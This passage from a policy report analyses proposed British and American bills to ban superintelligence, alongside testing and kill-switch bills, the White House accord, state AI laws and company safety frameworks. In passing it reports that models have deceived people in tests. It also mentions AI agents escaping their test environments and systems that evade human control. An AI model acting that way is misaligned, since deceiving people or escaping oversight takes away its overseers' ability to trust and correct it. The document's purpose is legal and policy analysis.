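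MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines a path to a ban that would ease the problem. In the first stage, the United States and China would each track AI chips and research at home, before any agreement limited training, so some of the domestic systems needed would already exist when the ban began.

Companies' influence might be greatest over how an agreement not to build superintelligence ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found that none sets criteria for when its purpose has been achieved and it should lapse. An AI agreement would probably need such criteria, since most proposals are meant to last only until the technology is safe. Finke expects organisations with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty sets, regardless of what the condition was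 for. If the treaty had a fixed expiry date instead, companies that expected the ban to lapse could spend the final year preparing for a larger training run.

Finke recommends a fixed period for a new organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke would also let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest builder has taken about that long to complete a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI proposes 12 months' notice, during which the other members could make sure that the departing state did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. In the United States, most of that capacity belongs to private companies, so the government would need the legal power to take chips away from them if it agreed to this clause.

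## Bills that would forbid companies to build superintelligence

Two bills introduced in September 2026, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in London and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Washington, would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Neither is law. Both would give a government power over companies that a pledge alone does not. The British bill would criminalise particular kinds of research, whatever the size of the model, while the American bill would halt the largest training runs until a new federal department had written safety rules.

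### The British bill

Alex Sobel presented the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The clauses described here come from the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft ControlAI released before the bill's introduction. Parliament's version may differ in wording or numbering.

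Clause 3 defines superintelligence as any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to neutralise, circumvent, subvert or otherwise defeat the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on how the system compares with human intelligence. A system that outperformed every living scientist would fall outside it if it could not defeat any of these bodies, though such a system is hard to imagine. A much less capable system could fall within it if it were good enough at breaking into police networks.

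Nobody would want to find out by experiment whether a system can defeat the army, so the draft also covers three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs, starting with computing power. The home secretary could designate large suppliers, which would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier that suspected an offence would have to report it.
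- **Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists four: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction.
- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The only one the draft names is automating AI research.

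The draft would mostly require suppliers of computing power to keep records. It sets no compute threshold, so a company could train as large a model as it liked. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid material improvements in the four skills. Automating AI research would be a crime in itself.

Clause 7 creates two further offences. A person commits the first by intentionally doing work designed to develop a superintelligence or make one easier to develop. A person without that aim commits the second by being reckless, meaning that their work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence and a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would not have gone ahead. The court must presume a substantial risk if the work has materially improved one of the four skills.

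People charged with the intentional offence could not defend themselves by arguing that they hoped to produce benefits, that they were following a voluntary code such as the White House accord or a company's own safety policy, or that the work was a side project of other research. A court deciding whether somebody was reckless would consider the precautions they took, but would ignore extra ones designed to manage a superintelligence after its creation.

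The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. After a conviction, the court must also order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of the model's weights, data, code and computers. The same penalties apply to automating AI research, so in theory an engineer could go to prison for life for working on a project that never produced anything dangerous.

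The home secretary would get strong powers to investigate companies. Inspectors could enter offices and data centres, operate a company's models and test them without letting the company watch. The home secretary could suspend an activity. If a company's model was approaching a dangerous level of skill, the home secretary could also issue an emergency direction lasting up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule. Refusing to comply would carry up to two years in prison. The draft would also give immunity to whistleblowers who report in good faith and have taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

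A government that passed this draft would make all three promises that a pledge on superintelligence could contain. It would ban anyone in Britain from developing superintelligence, and the ban would bind the Crown, which includes the government's own bodies. The home secretary would also have to seek a worldwide prohibition, report annually to Parliament and hold at least one ministerial meeting on the prohibition every six months, and anyone could check whether the meetings had taken place.

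The draft bill binds the Crown and has no exemption for spies or soldiers. It counts work designed to improve an AI system's independent hacking ability as helping to develop superintelligence. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, might commit an offence by building an autonomous hacking tool, and the Ministry of Defence might commit one by commissioning an AI that designs drones. A government that supported the rest of the bill could reject it for this reason alone.

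Much of the draft would also have no effect until the home secretary made regulations. The ban on building superintelligence would apply three months after the bill became law, but the ban on automating AI research would cover only what the regulations describe. The home secretary "must" make these regulations but has no deadline, whereas the whistleblowing rules have a deadline of six months. A reluctant government could therefore leave them unwritten. It could also decline to use its enforcement powers, because they belong to a minister, not an independent regulator. The minister may hand those powers to another public body but remains responsible for how that body uses them.

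The bill also contains more obvious mistakes. Clause 20 sets the fine for ignoring the training precautions, but it refers to clause 13(7), which is about reviewing a ministerial document, instead of clause 13(9), which contains the offence. A committee can easily correct such mistakes if a bill reaches that stage.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September with a narrower definition of superintelligence. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance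 across "most domains". The early wording might have banned a model that only equalled people at a dozen varied tasks.

Both versions include a second test, which a system meets if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This test is close to the British definition but harder to meet, since a system could defeat a country's police long before it could disempower humanity.

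The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

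A minister who did nothing would weaken the British bill's ban on automated research, but the American bill's pause would continue if the president refused to staff the new department. The companies would then lobby the government to hire regulators faster. A president who opposed the pause could instead tell prosecutors to ignore it, as Trump did with the TikTok law.

It is less clear how the bill treats what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with these characteristics. But Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes a system's ability to modify its own functions as a warning sign for officials to watch. If Casar's description is right, the ban could apply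 to products that millions of people use, because researchers have already caught current models deceiving people in tests.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. This would be an unusual federal penalty, since states normally charter American companies. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

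The sponsors base their argument partly on the companies' own statements. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, notes that Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous for their safeguards, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The bill would turn such statements into law. Some of the companies' employees support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

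### Bills that would test AI or switch it off

A year earlier, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a milder bill, S. 2938 (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No company could release such a model without taking part, and the fine for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day.

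S. 2938 defines superintelligence more strictly than the Sanders bill does. A system must, among other things, be able to work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and change itself in ways that could evade human control. The bill would have the Energy Department assess whether AI could reach superintelligence and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, but it wouldn't ban superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for keeping even nationalisation among the options, which suggests that some supporters of a worldwide halt see testing as a useful first step.

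Other bills would let the government stop a system in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend it or shut it down. The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

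A company could build a superintelligence and comply with the Kill Switch Act, provided the switch worked, which people who fear superintelligence doubt.

Sanders also has a less targeted bill from March 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. It would slow every company that needs more computers, whether or not that company was working on superintelligence, but would not affect existing data centres.

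| Bill | What it targets | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Main penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK, ControlAI's draft) | AI that can defeat state authorities | Building it, recklessly risking it, or automating AI research | Home secretary | Life in prison; fine of £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater; forfeiture | Presented 8 September; government will not back it |
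| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | AI that exceeds humans in most domains or could disempower humanity | Building it, or breaking the pause at 10^25 operations | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Introduced 23 September; Sanders plans to revive it in January |
| S. 2938 (US) | Models above 10^26 operations | Releasing one without taking part in testing | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025; sent to the Commerce Committee |
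| Frontier Act (US) | AI developers, with duties depending on revenue and resources | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Department | Civil or criminal penalties | Introduced July 2026 |

### One company under each bill

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion and a valuation of $1.4 trillion has announced that it is trying to build superintelligence. It has staff and data centres in Britain and the United States. Its models choose research questions, run the experiments and train their successors, and its engineers read a weekly report on the results.

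Under the British draft, the company would be committing an offence once the home secretary had made the regulations. Its models do AI research with "material autonomy", because they set the agenda and nobody approves each major stage in advance. Prosecutors could use the company's announcement as evidence that it intended to build superintelligence, but they could secure a conviction for automating research without it, so the company would gain little by deleting the word "superintelligence" from its website.

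A company might gain more by having a person approve each major stage beforehand, because the models would then no longer have material autonomy. For the four precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on automated research has no such test. An engineer who clicked "approve" on 200 experiments in a morning might be enough to make the research legal. On this reading, OpenAI's current research "intern", which works under human direction, would probably be lawful. The automated researcher OpenAI plans for March 2028 could be lawful too if someone approved the questions it chose.

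If a British court convicted the company, the 10% fine would be at most $2 billion. If continuing were worth 1% of the company's valuation, or $14 billion, the fine would not deter it even if conviction were certain. The daily fines would add about $2.7 million a day, or $1 billion a year, and would take 12 years to make up the difference. Clause 10 treats every day of a continuing offence as a new offence. If a court could impose the full 10% for each day, a fortnight would cost the company $28 billion, but the separate daily fine suggests that the drafters did not intend this.

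A fine based on turnover is weakest against a company with no revenue. If Safe Superintelligence Inc. had no revenue and operated in Britain, its maximum fine would be £18 million, less than 0.1% of the $32 billion valuation that the press reported in 2025.

Forfeiture and prison are the real deterrents. If the court destroys the model, the company loses the $14 billion gain. But this works only for copies that British authorities can reach, so a backup in Texas would survive unless American officials helped. The threat of prison doesn't depend on where the files are, and executives would have to serve the sentence themselves, whereas shareholders can cover a fine. Clause 22 extends liability to anyone partly responsible for an offence, so engineers would have to consider the risk too, and they can leave for other jobs more easily than the company can change its purpose.

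The American bill would immediately stop the company's next large training run. The company could probably go on selling its present models, since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. He also said it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", so the company would have to stop its automated research. Without that provision, it could keep automating research with models trained just below the threshold.

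If the government dissolved the company, its owners would lose up to $1.4 trillion, so a 1% chance of dissolution would be enough to offset a $14 billion gain. But the company might reasonably think the chance is below 1%, because dissolving it would ruin many savers and cut off innocent customers. Sending a chief executive to prison for 20 years would harm far fewer bystanders, so it is the more believable penalty.

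S. 2938 would let the company continue its work, but it would have to give federal testers access to each new model before release. If it refused and released the model anyway, the minimum fine would be $365 million a year, less than 2% of its turnover. The Kill Switch Act would require it to install a switch. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend its work only by showing that a catastrophe was imminent, and the company would reply that the Friday reports had shown no catastrophe so far.

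### Vague definitions

According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, regulators enforcing the American ban would have to decide when improvements across a range of abilities become unacceptable. They would first need to know which humans to compare the system with, and neither the sponsors' release nor their early summary specifies this. Suppose officials drew up a list of 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beat the typical adult at 70 of them but the best specialist at only 15. Its developers could face 20 years in prison if the comparison is with the typical adult, because the model exceeds humans in most tasks, but they would not have violated the ban if the comparison is with the best specialist.

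American courts strike down criminal laws that are this vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law because people could not tell which crimes it covered. Congress could avoid this problem by naming the comparison group and the tests, though companies could then design their models to fall just short of that standard.

The British definition does not compare AI with people, and the precursor offences mean that prosecutors rarely need to prove that a system could defeat the armed forces. But the precursors are themselves vague, because an improvement in a skill is "material" if an expert evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase. A general model that gets better at programming also gets better at hacking, since the two draw on much the same knowledge. Clause 13 therefore requires developers to manage abilities that could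 carry over into the four skills.

If the home secretary enforced this strictly, it would prevent most frontier training in Britain, even of models well short of superintelligence. ControlAI might not mind that, but an MP who voted to ban superintelligence might not expect the law to block ordinary new chatbots. As a check, the draft requires the home secretary to show Parliament, before making the rules, that they restrict no more than the identified risks require, and to review that assessment at least every six months.

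### Models already above the threshold

The American pause has a clear threshold, but the industry passed it long ago. Outside estimates suggest that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and many later models have used more. The pause would therefore cover almost any new model from a frontier company, including models that are not superintelligent. This seems deliberate, since Sanders wants to "hit the brakes" on advanced AI in general until there are rules.

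The sponsors' release and early summary leave unclear whether a company could keep updating models it has already trained. If the pause covers updates, it would also stop a company from retraining a model to fix a security weakness, which would make the public less safe. If it doesn't, a company might add a great deal of new ability and call it maintenance. A sensible version would probably allow updates that remove dangerous abilities and have the department check that they don't add others.

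The threshold can also miss capable models trained with efficient methods. DeepSeek trained its leading model of 2024 on roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the American limit. The ban on superintelligence would still apply to a model below the threshold, but officials would be less likely to know that it existed.

### Constitutional challenges

AI companies would almost certainly challenge the American bill in court, probably over free speech, property rights and the powers of the new department.

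American courts treat computer code as speech, so a company could argue that a ban on developing a model violates the First Amendment. The government's best answer is that it is regulating what a system can do, not the ideas it expresses. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, when it upheld an order against publishing code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A rule against models that can deceive humans would be harder to defend, since it sounds like a rule about the content of a model's output, and the Supreme Court has protected even some deliberate lies. The British draft partly addresses this problem, because its definition of manipulation leaves out attempts to persuade people to express opinions that the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

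A company could also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment for data centres and models it could no longer use as planned. The precedents mostly favour the government. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. In 2002 it held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property. A temporary pause on training resembles that freeze, though a pause with no end date would be easier to challenge. The government's case would be weaker if it destroyed a model that had been legal when the company trained it.

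Finally, a company might argue that Congress had given the department too much power to make law. Congress may delegate if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide officials. The Supreme Court applied that standard generously in 2025, when it upheld a federal fund for telephone and internet services. The bill's ban and compute threshold should survive because Congress would set them. The conditions for a charter are more open to this challenge because the department would write them.

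A related change in 2024 may matter more in practice. Federal judges must now interpret unclear laws themselves, without deferring to the agency that enforces them. Even if the department published a careful test for when AI exceeds humans in "most domains", a judge could disagree with it. If Congress wants experts to decide, the bill has to give them that power explicitly.

### Relocation and foreign rivals

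Clause 38 of the British draft limits its offences to activities carried out in the United Kingdom, including work for which a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational steps happens there. If researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters designed a superintelligence there and trained it on computers in Iowa, they would probably still be breaking the law. They would not be if they moved to California first, because the draft does not cover activities carried out wholly abroad.

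Companies moving abroad would do less damage to a ban in the United States, where most of the leading companies already are. Moving thousands of staff and tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips would take years, and the bill would use export controls to stop superintelligence from being developed elsewhere. The more serious worry is that foreign companies would carry on. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would require the department and the State Department to pursue such an agreement, but in the meantime the pause would apply only to Americans.

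Sobel has a better reply to the argument about a race. Writing in PoliticsHome, he says an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as the rest of the world. If he is right, a country gains nothing by building it first, and a ban at home protects the country from its own companies even if rivals continue. The ban would not protect it from the rivals' systems, so Sobel also wants an international agreement. This reasoning would not convince somebody who believes that superintelligence can be controlled, and the disagreement about bans is largely about whether it can be.

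The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that the American ban would sacrifice the benefits of better AI. In a statement from ITIF (2026), its president, Daniel Castro, called the ban "a profound mistake" and said more capable AI could speed up medicine, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs too, and that much AI would continue. His reply is convincing for the permanent ban but less so for the pause. Until the government had set up a department, the pause would also hold up models that are better than today's but not superintelligent, some of which would presumably be useful to doctors.

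Some people who share the sponsors' fears think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He did not describe that approach in the statement, though he had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

### Prospects in 2027

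Sobel's bill is very unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an MP who is not acting for the government, and Burnham's government has said it will not back it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely pass because Parliament has so little time for them, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue. Private members' bills did end hanging for murder in 1965 and legalise most abortions in 1967, but in both cases the government of the day found time for them.

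The government could still adopt the bill's registers of who is buying large amounts of computing power. These would fit its stated preference for narrow measures against security risks, and would be far easier to argue for than a ban. Ministers could also use them to see which companies were able to build superintelligence in Britain.

Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Sanders intends to reintroduce his then, according to TechRadar. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that he and Casar said in September the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, which they did. The committee chairs who refused to take it up will lose their posts, so a hearing is now much more likely.

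The bill would be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so some Republicans would have to agree. Trump would probably veto a ban. He told the UN in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Democrats are not united behind a ban. Sanders and Casar come from the party's left, and potential presidential candidates such as Governor Wes Moore of Maryland have released their own AI plans.

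The bills with sponsors from both parties have better chances of passing, but they would permit superintelligence. Testing has support on the right as well as the left. A draft AI bill from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, contains an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", the same name that S. 2938 uses. A kill switch provision might also pass, perhaps as part of a larger bill that Trump wants for other reasons.

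If Congress passes a testing law in 2027, supporters of a ban should check whether it lets officials refuse permission for a model after testing it. S. 2938 requires companies to take part in the tests but does not require their models to pass. Adding that requirement, with a clear list of abilities that count as failure, would achieve much of what the Sanders bill would, without a vote to ban superintelligence.

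## What the companies are bound by today

Neither ban is in force, so a government that made the pledge today would have to enforce it with existing rules: a voluntary accord, several transparency laws, the companies' own safety policies, and trade and emergency powers that legislators wrote for other purposes. None of these prohibits a company from building an AI system above a given level of ability.

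### The White House accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed for their companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore does not cover Microsoft's superintelligence team.

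The text has 308 words. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of it, including four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
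2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The signatories wrote only that "we believe each company should implement" these layers, which is weaker than the list suggests. A former reviewer at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which vets foreign takeovers for security risks, criticizes this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. When CFIUS imposes conditions on a company, the law requires them to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The reviewer writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because nobody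 could ever show that a company had broken it. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards.

That reading is slightly too harsh, because the accord ends by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", a claim about what the signatories themselves will do. But the accord would still fail the CFIUS test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The White House did not directly answer when the Associated Press asked how it would monitor the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. In the same report, Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, compared the accord unfavourably with the voluntary commitments that companies made to Joe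 Biden's administration in 2023, which at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

Some companies have acted on it. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and Anthropic told the agency that it was bringing in independent evaluators. The board committee might also make it easier to hold directors liable. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore warnings about a risk central to the business. Boeing's directors settled such a case over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million in 2021. A committee that receives regular safety reports cannot easily claim that it had no warning. However, shareholders sue over losses to the company, and a superintelligence might be very profitable until something went wrong.

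The main problem for a pledge is that the accord requires companies to monitor capabilities but sets no level at which they must stop. OpenAI or Meta could keep all four layers running, build a superintelligence, and still comply with the accord.

Existing antitrust law might even discourage the companies from agreeing on such a level among themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Antitrust law usually punishes agreements between competitors to hold back a product, whatever the motive.

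### Whether the FTC could enforce it

The accord might still have some legal effect through the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of a privacy professionals' association, argues that the agency can enforce commitments like these (*A view from DC*). Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the agency has long treated a company's breach of its public promises as deception. Facebook, now Meta, accepted a 20-year order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

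The Facebook case also shows how slow this route is. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order and then prove a violation, which took seven years in Facebook's case. The agency would also have to show that a broken promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, and a statement worded as "we believe" is a weak basis for such a case.

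The FTC under its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also reluctant to restrict what AI can do. In late 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake reviews, because it said the order burdened innovation. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes a "dual approach", in which the agency pursues companies that lie about their AI products but has cut back enforcement over what the products can do. A ban on superintelligence would require the second kind of enforcement, since it would restrict what AI can do.

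The agency is nevertheless investigating the companies, as *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the day after the accord. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR, and focuses on safety controls, consumer data and AI agents that escaped their test environments. Executives could be forced to testify, but *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes the line "We're not telling them to stop". Trump has also put Ferguson on the new Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep America ahead in AI.

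Even if the FTC enforced the accord vigorously, it could hold a company only to what the company had promised, and none of the six signatories promised not to build superintelligence.

### The binding laws

Four laws impose mandatory duties on frontier companies: the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Models already on the market before August 2025 have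 until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

The AI Act bans uses such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, but it lets a company build a model of any ability if the company manages the risks. The closest thing to a power to stop a model is Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. The Commission could probably use this against a superintelligence on sale in Europe, since the act's recitals list loss of human control and models that train other models among the possible risks.

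The act would be much harder to use before a model goes on sale, because it excludes research and development on models that are not yet on the market. A recital suggests that its duties also do not cover a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used an automated researcher only internally would cite both passages. It might lose, particularly if it used the researcher to improve products it sells in Europe, but the argument could take years.

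California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and imposes most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens lives. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including through a model evading its developer's control.

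This is useful to a government that wants to know how close companies are to superintelligence. But each company decides which abilities count as dangerous and what it will do about them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Safe Superintelligence Inc. would avoid most of the duties as long as its revenue stayed low, no matter how much computing power it used.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. That ban would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous to release, though it did not name superintelligence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended act replaces the ban with duties close to California's. Companies will have 72 hours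 to report a safety incident, and the fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two state laws by requiring safety audits. An audit can reveal that a company has broken its own rules, which the company's own transparency report might not. California has since passed laws to check the auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. None of the state laws limits how capable an AI system can be.

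The penalties are small compared with the possible gains. The company in the previous section's example had annual turnover of $20 billion and stood to gain $14 billion by continuing. Its maximum EU fine would be $600 million. In California, it would take 14,000 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel out the gain.

One advantage of state laws over the accord is that the president does not control the officials who enforce them. Trump has tried to weaken these laws through Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which had the Justice Department challenge them in court and told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides them. Moriarty (2026) argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the FTC's draft statement of July 2026 made no serious case that federal law overrides them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless a court strikes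 them down or Congress overrides them.

Britain has no equivalent law for frontier models. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the purchase of companies and sensitive technology, and in July 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could also use it to stop the sale of a London AI laboratory, but not to stop the laboratory's research. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to developers who don't offer their systems to the public, so a Chinese company could build a superintelligence without breaching them if it kept the system private.

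### Company safety frameworks

The frameworks that California requires companies to publish began as voluntary policies. A typical framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards it will have in place before a model reaches each level of ability.

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause training more capable models if safeguards could not keep up. A leading frontier company had voluntarily made a conditional pledge much like the ones campaigners want from governments.

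The pledge lasted less than two and a half years. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy added regular risk reports and a safety roadmap.

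A reasonable defence of this change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Anthropic also announced the change openly, when it could have left a promise on its website that it no longer meant to honour. But the old promise would have been most valuable in the situation Kaplan described, with rivals close behind and stopping expensive. Schelling's house buyer could not raise his offer because he had made a bet with a stranger, whereas no outsider could hold Anthropic to its promise, so the company was free to cancel it.

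OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta recently updated its standards for training and releasing its most capable models, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Under California's law, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large company breaks its own framework. But the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore delete a promise to stop before having to keep it. The public would at least find out, and a government could treat the deletion as a warning.

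A national pledge based on the frameworks would depend on text that the companies control. It would be better to copy the strictest version of each framework into law, which is roughly what Sanders and Casar say their bill would do.

### The order against Anthropic

The US government has shown it can act much faster than any of these rules allow. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which federal officials can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that companies would take part voluntarily. The government kept the procedure secret, and in September a coalition organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still asking Trump to publish it.

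Ten days after the June order, the government used compulsion instead. Anthropic received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had announced that week. Fortune (2026) noted that the ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Late that evening, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer rather than try to sort users by nationality.

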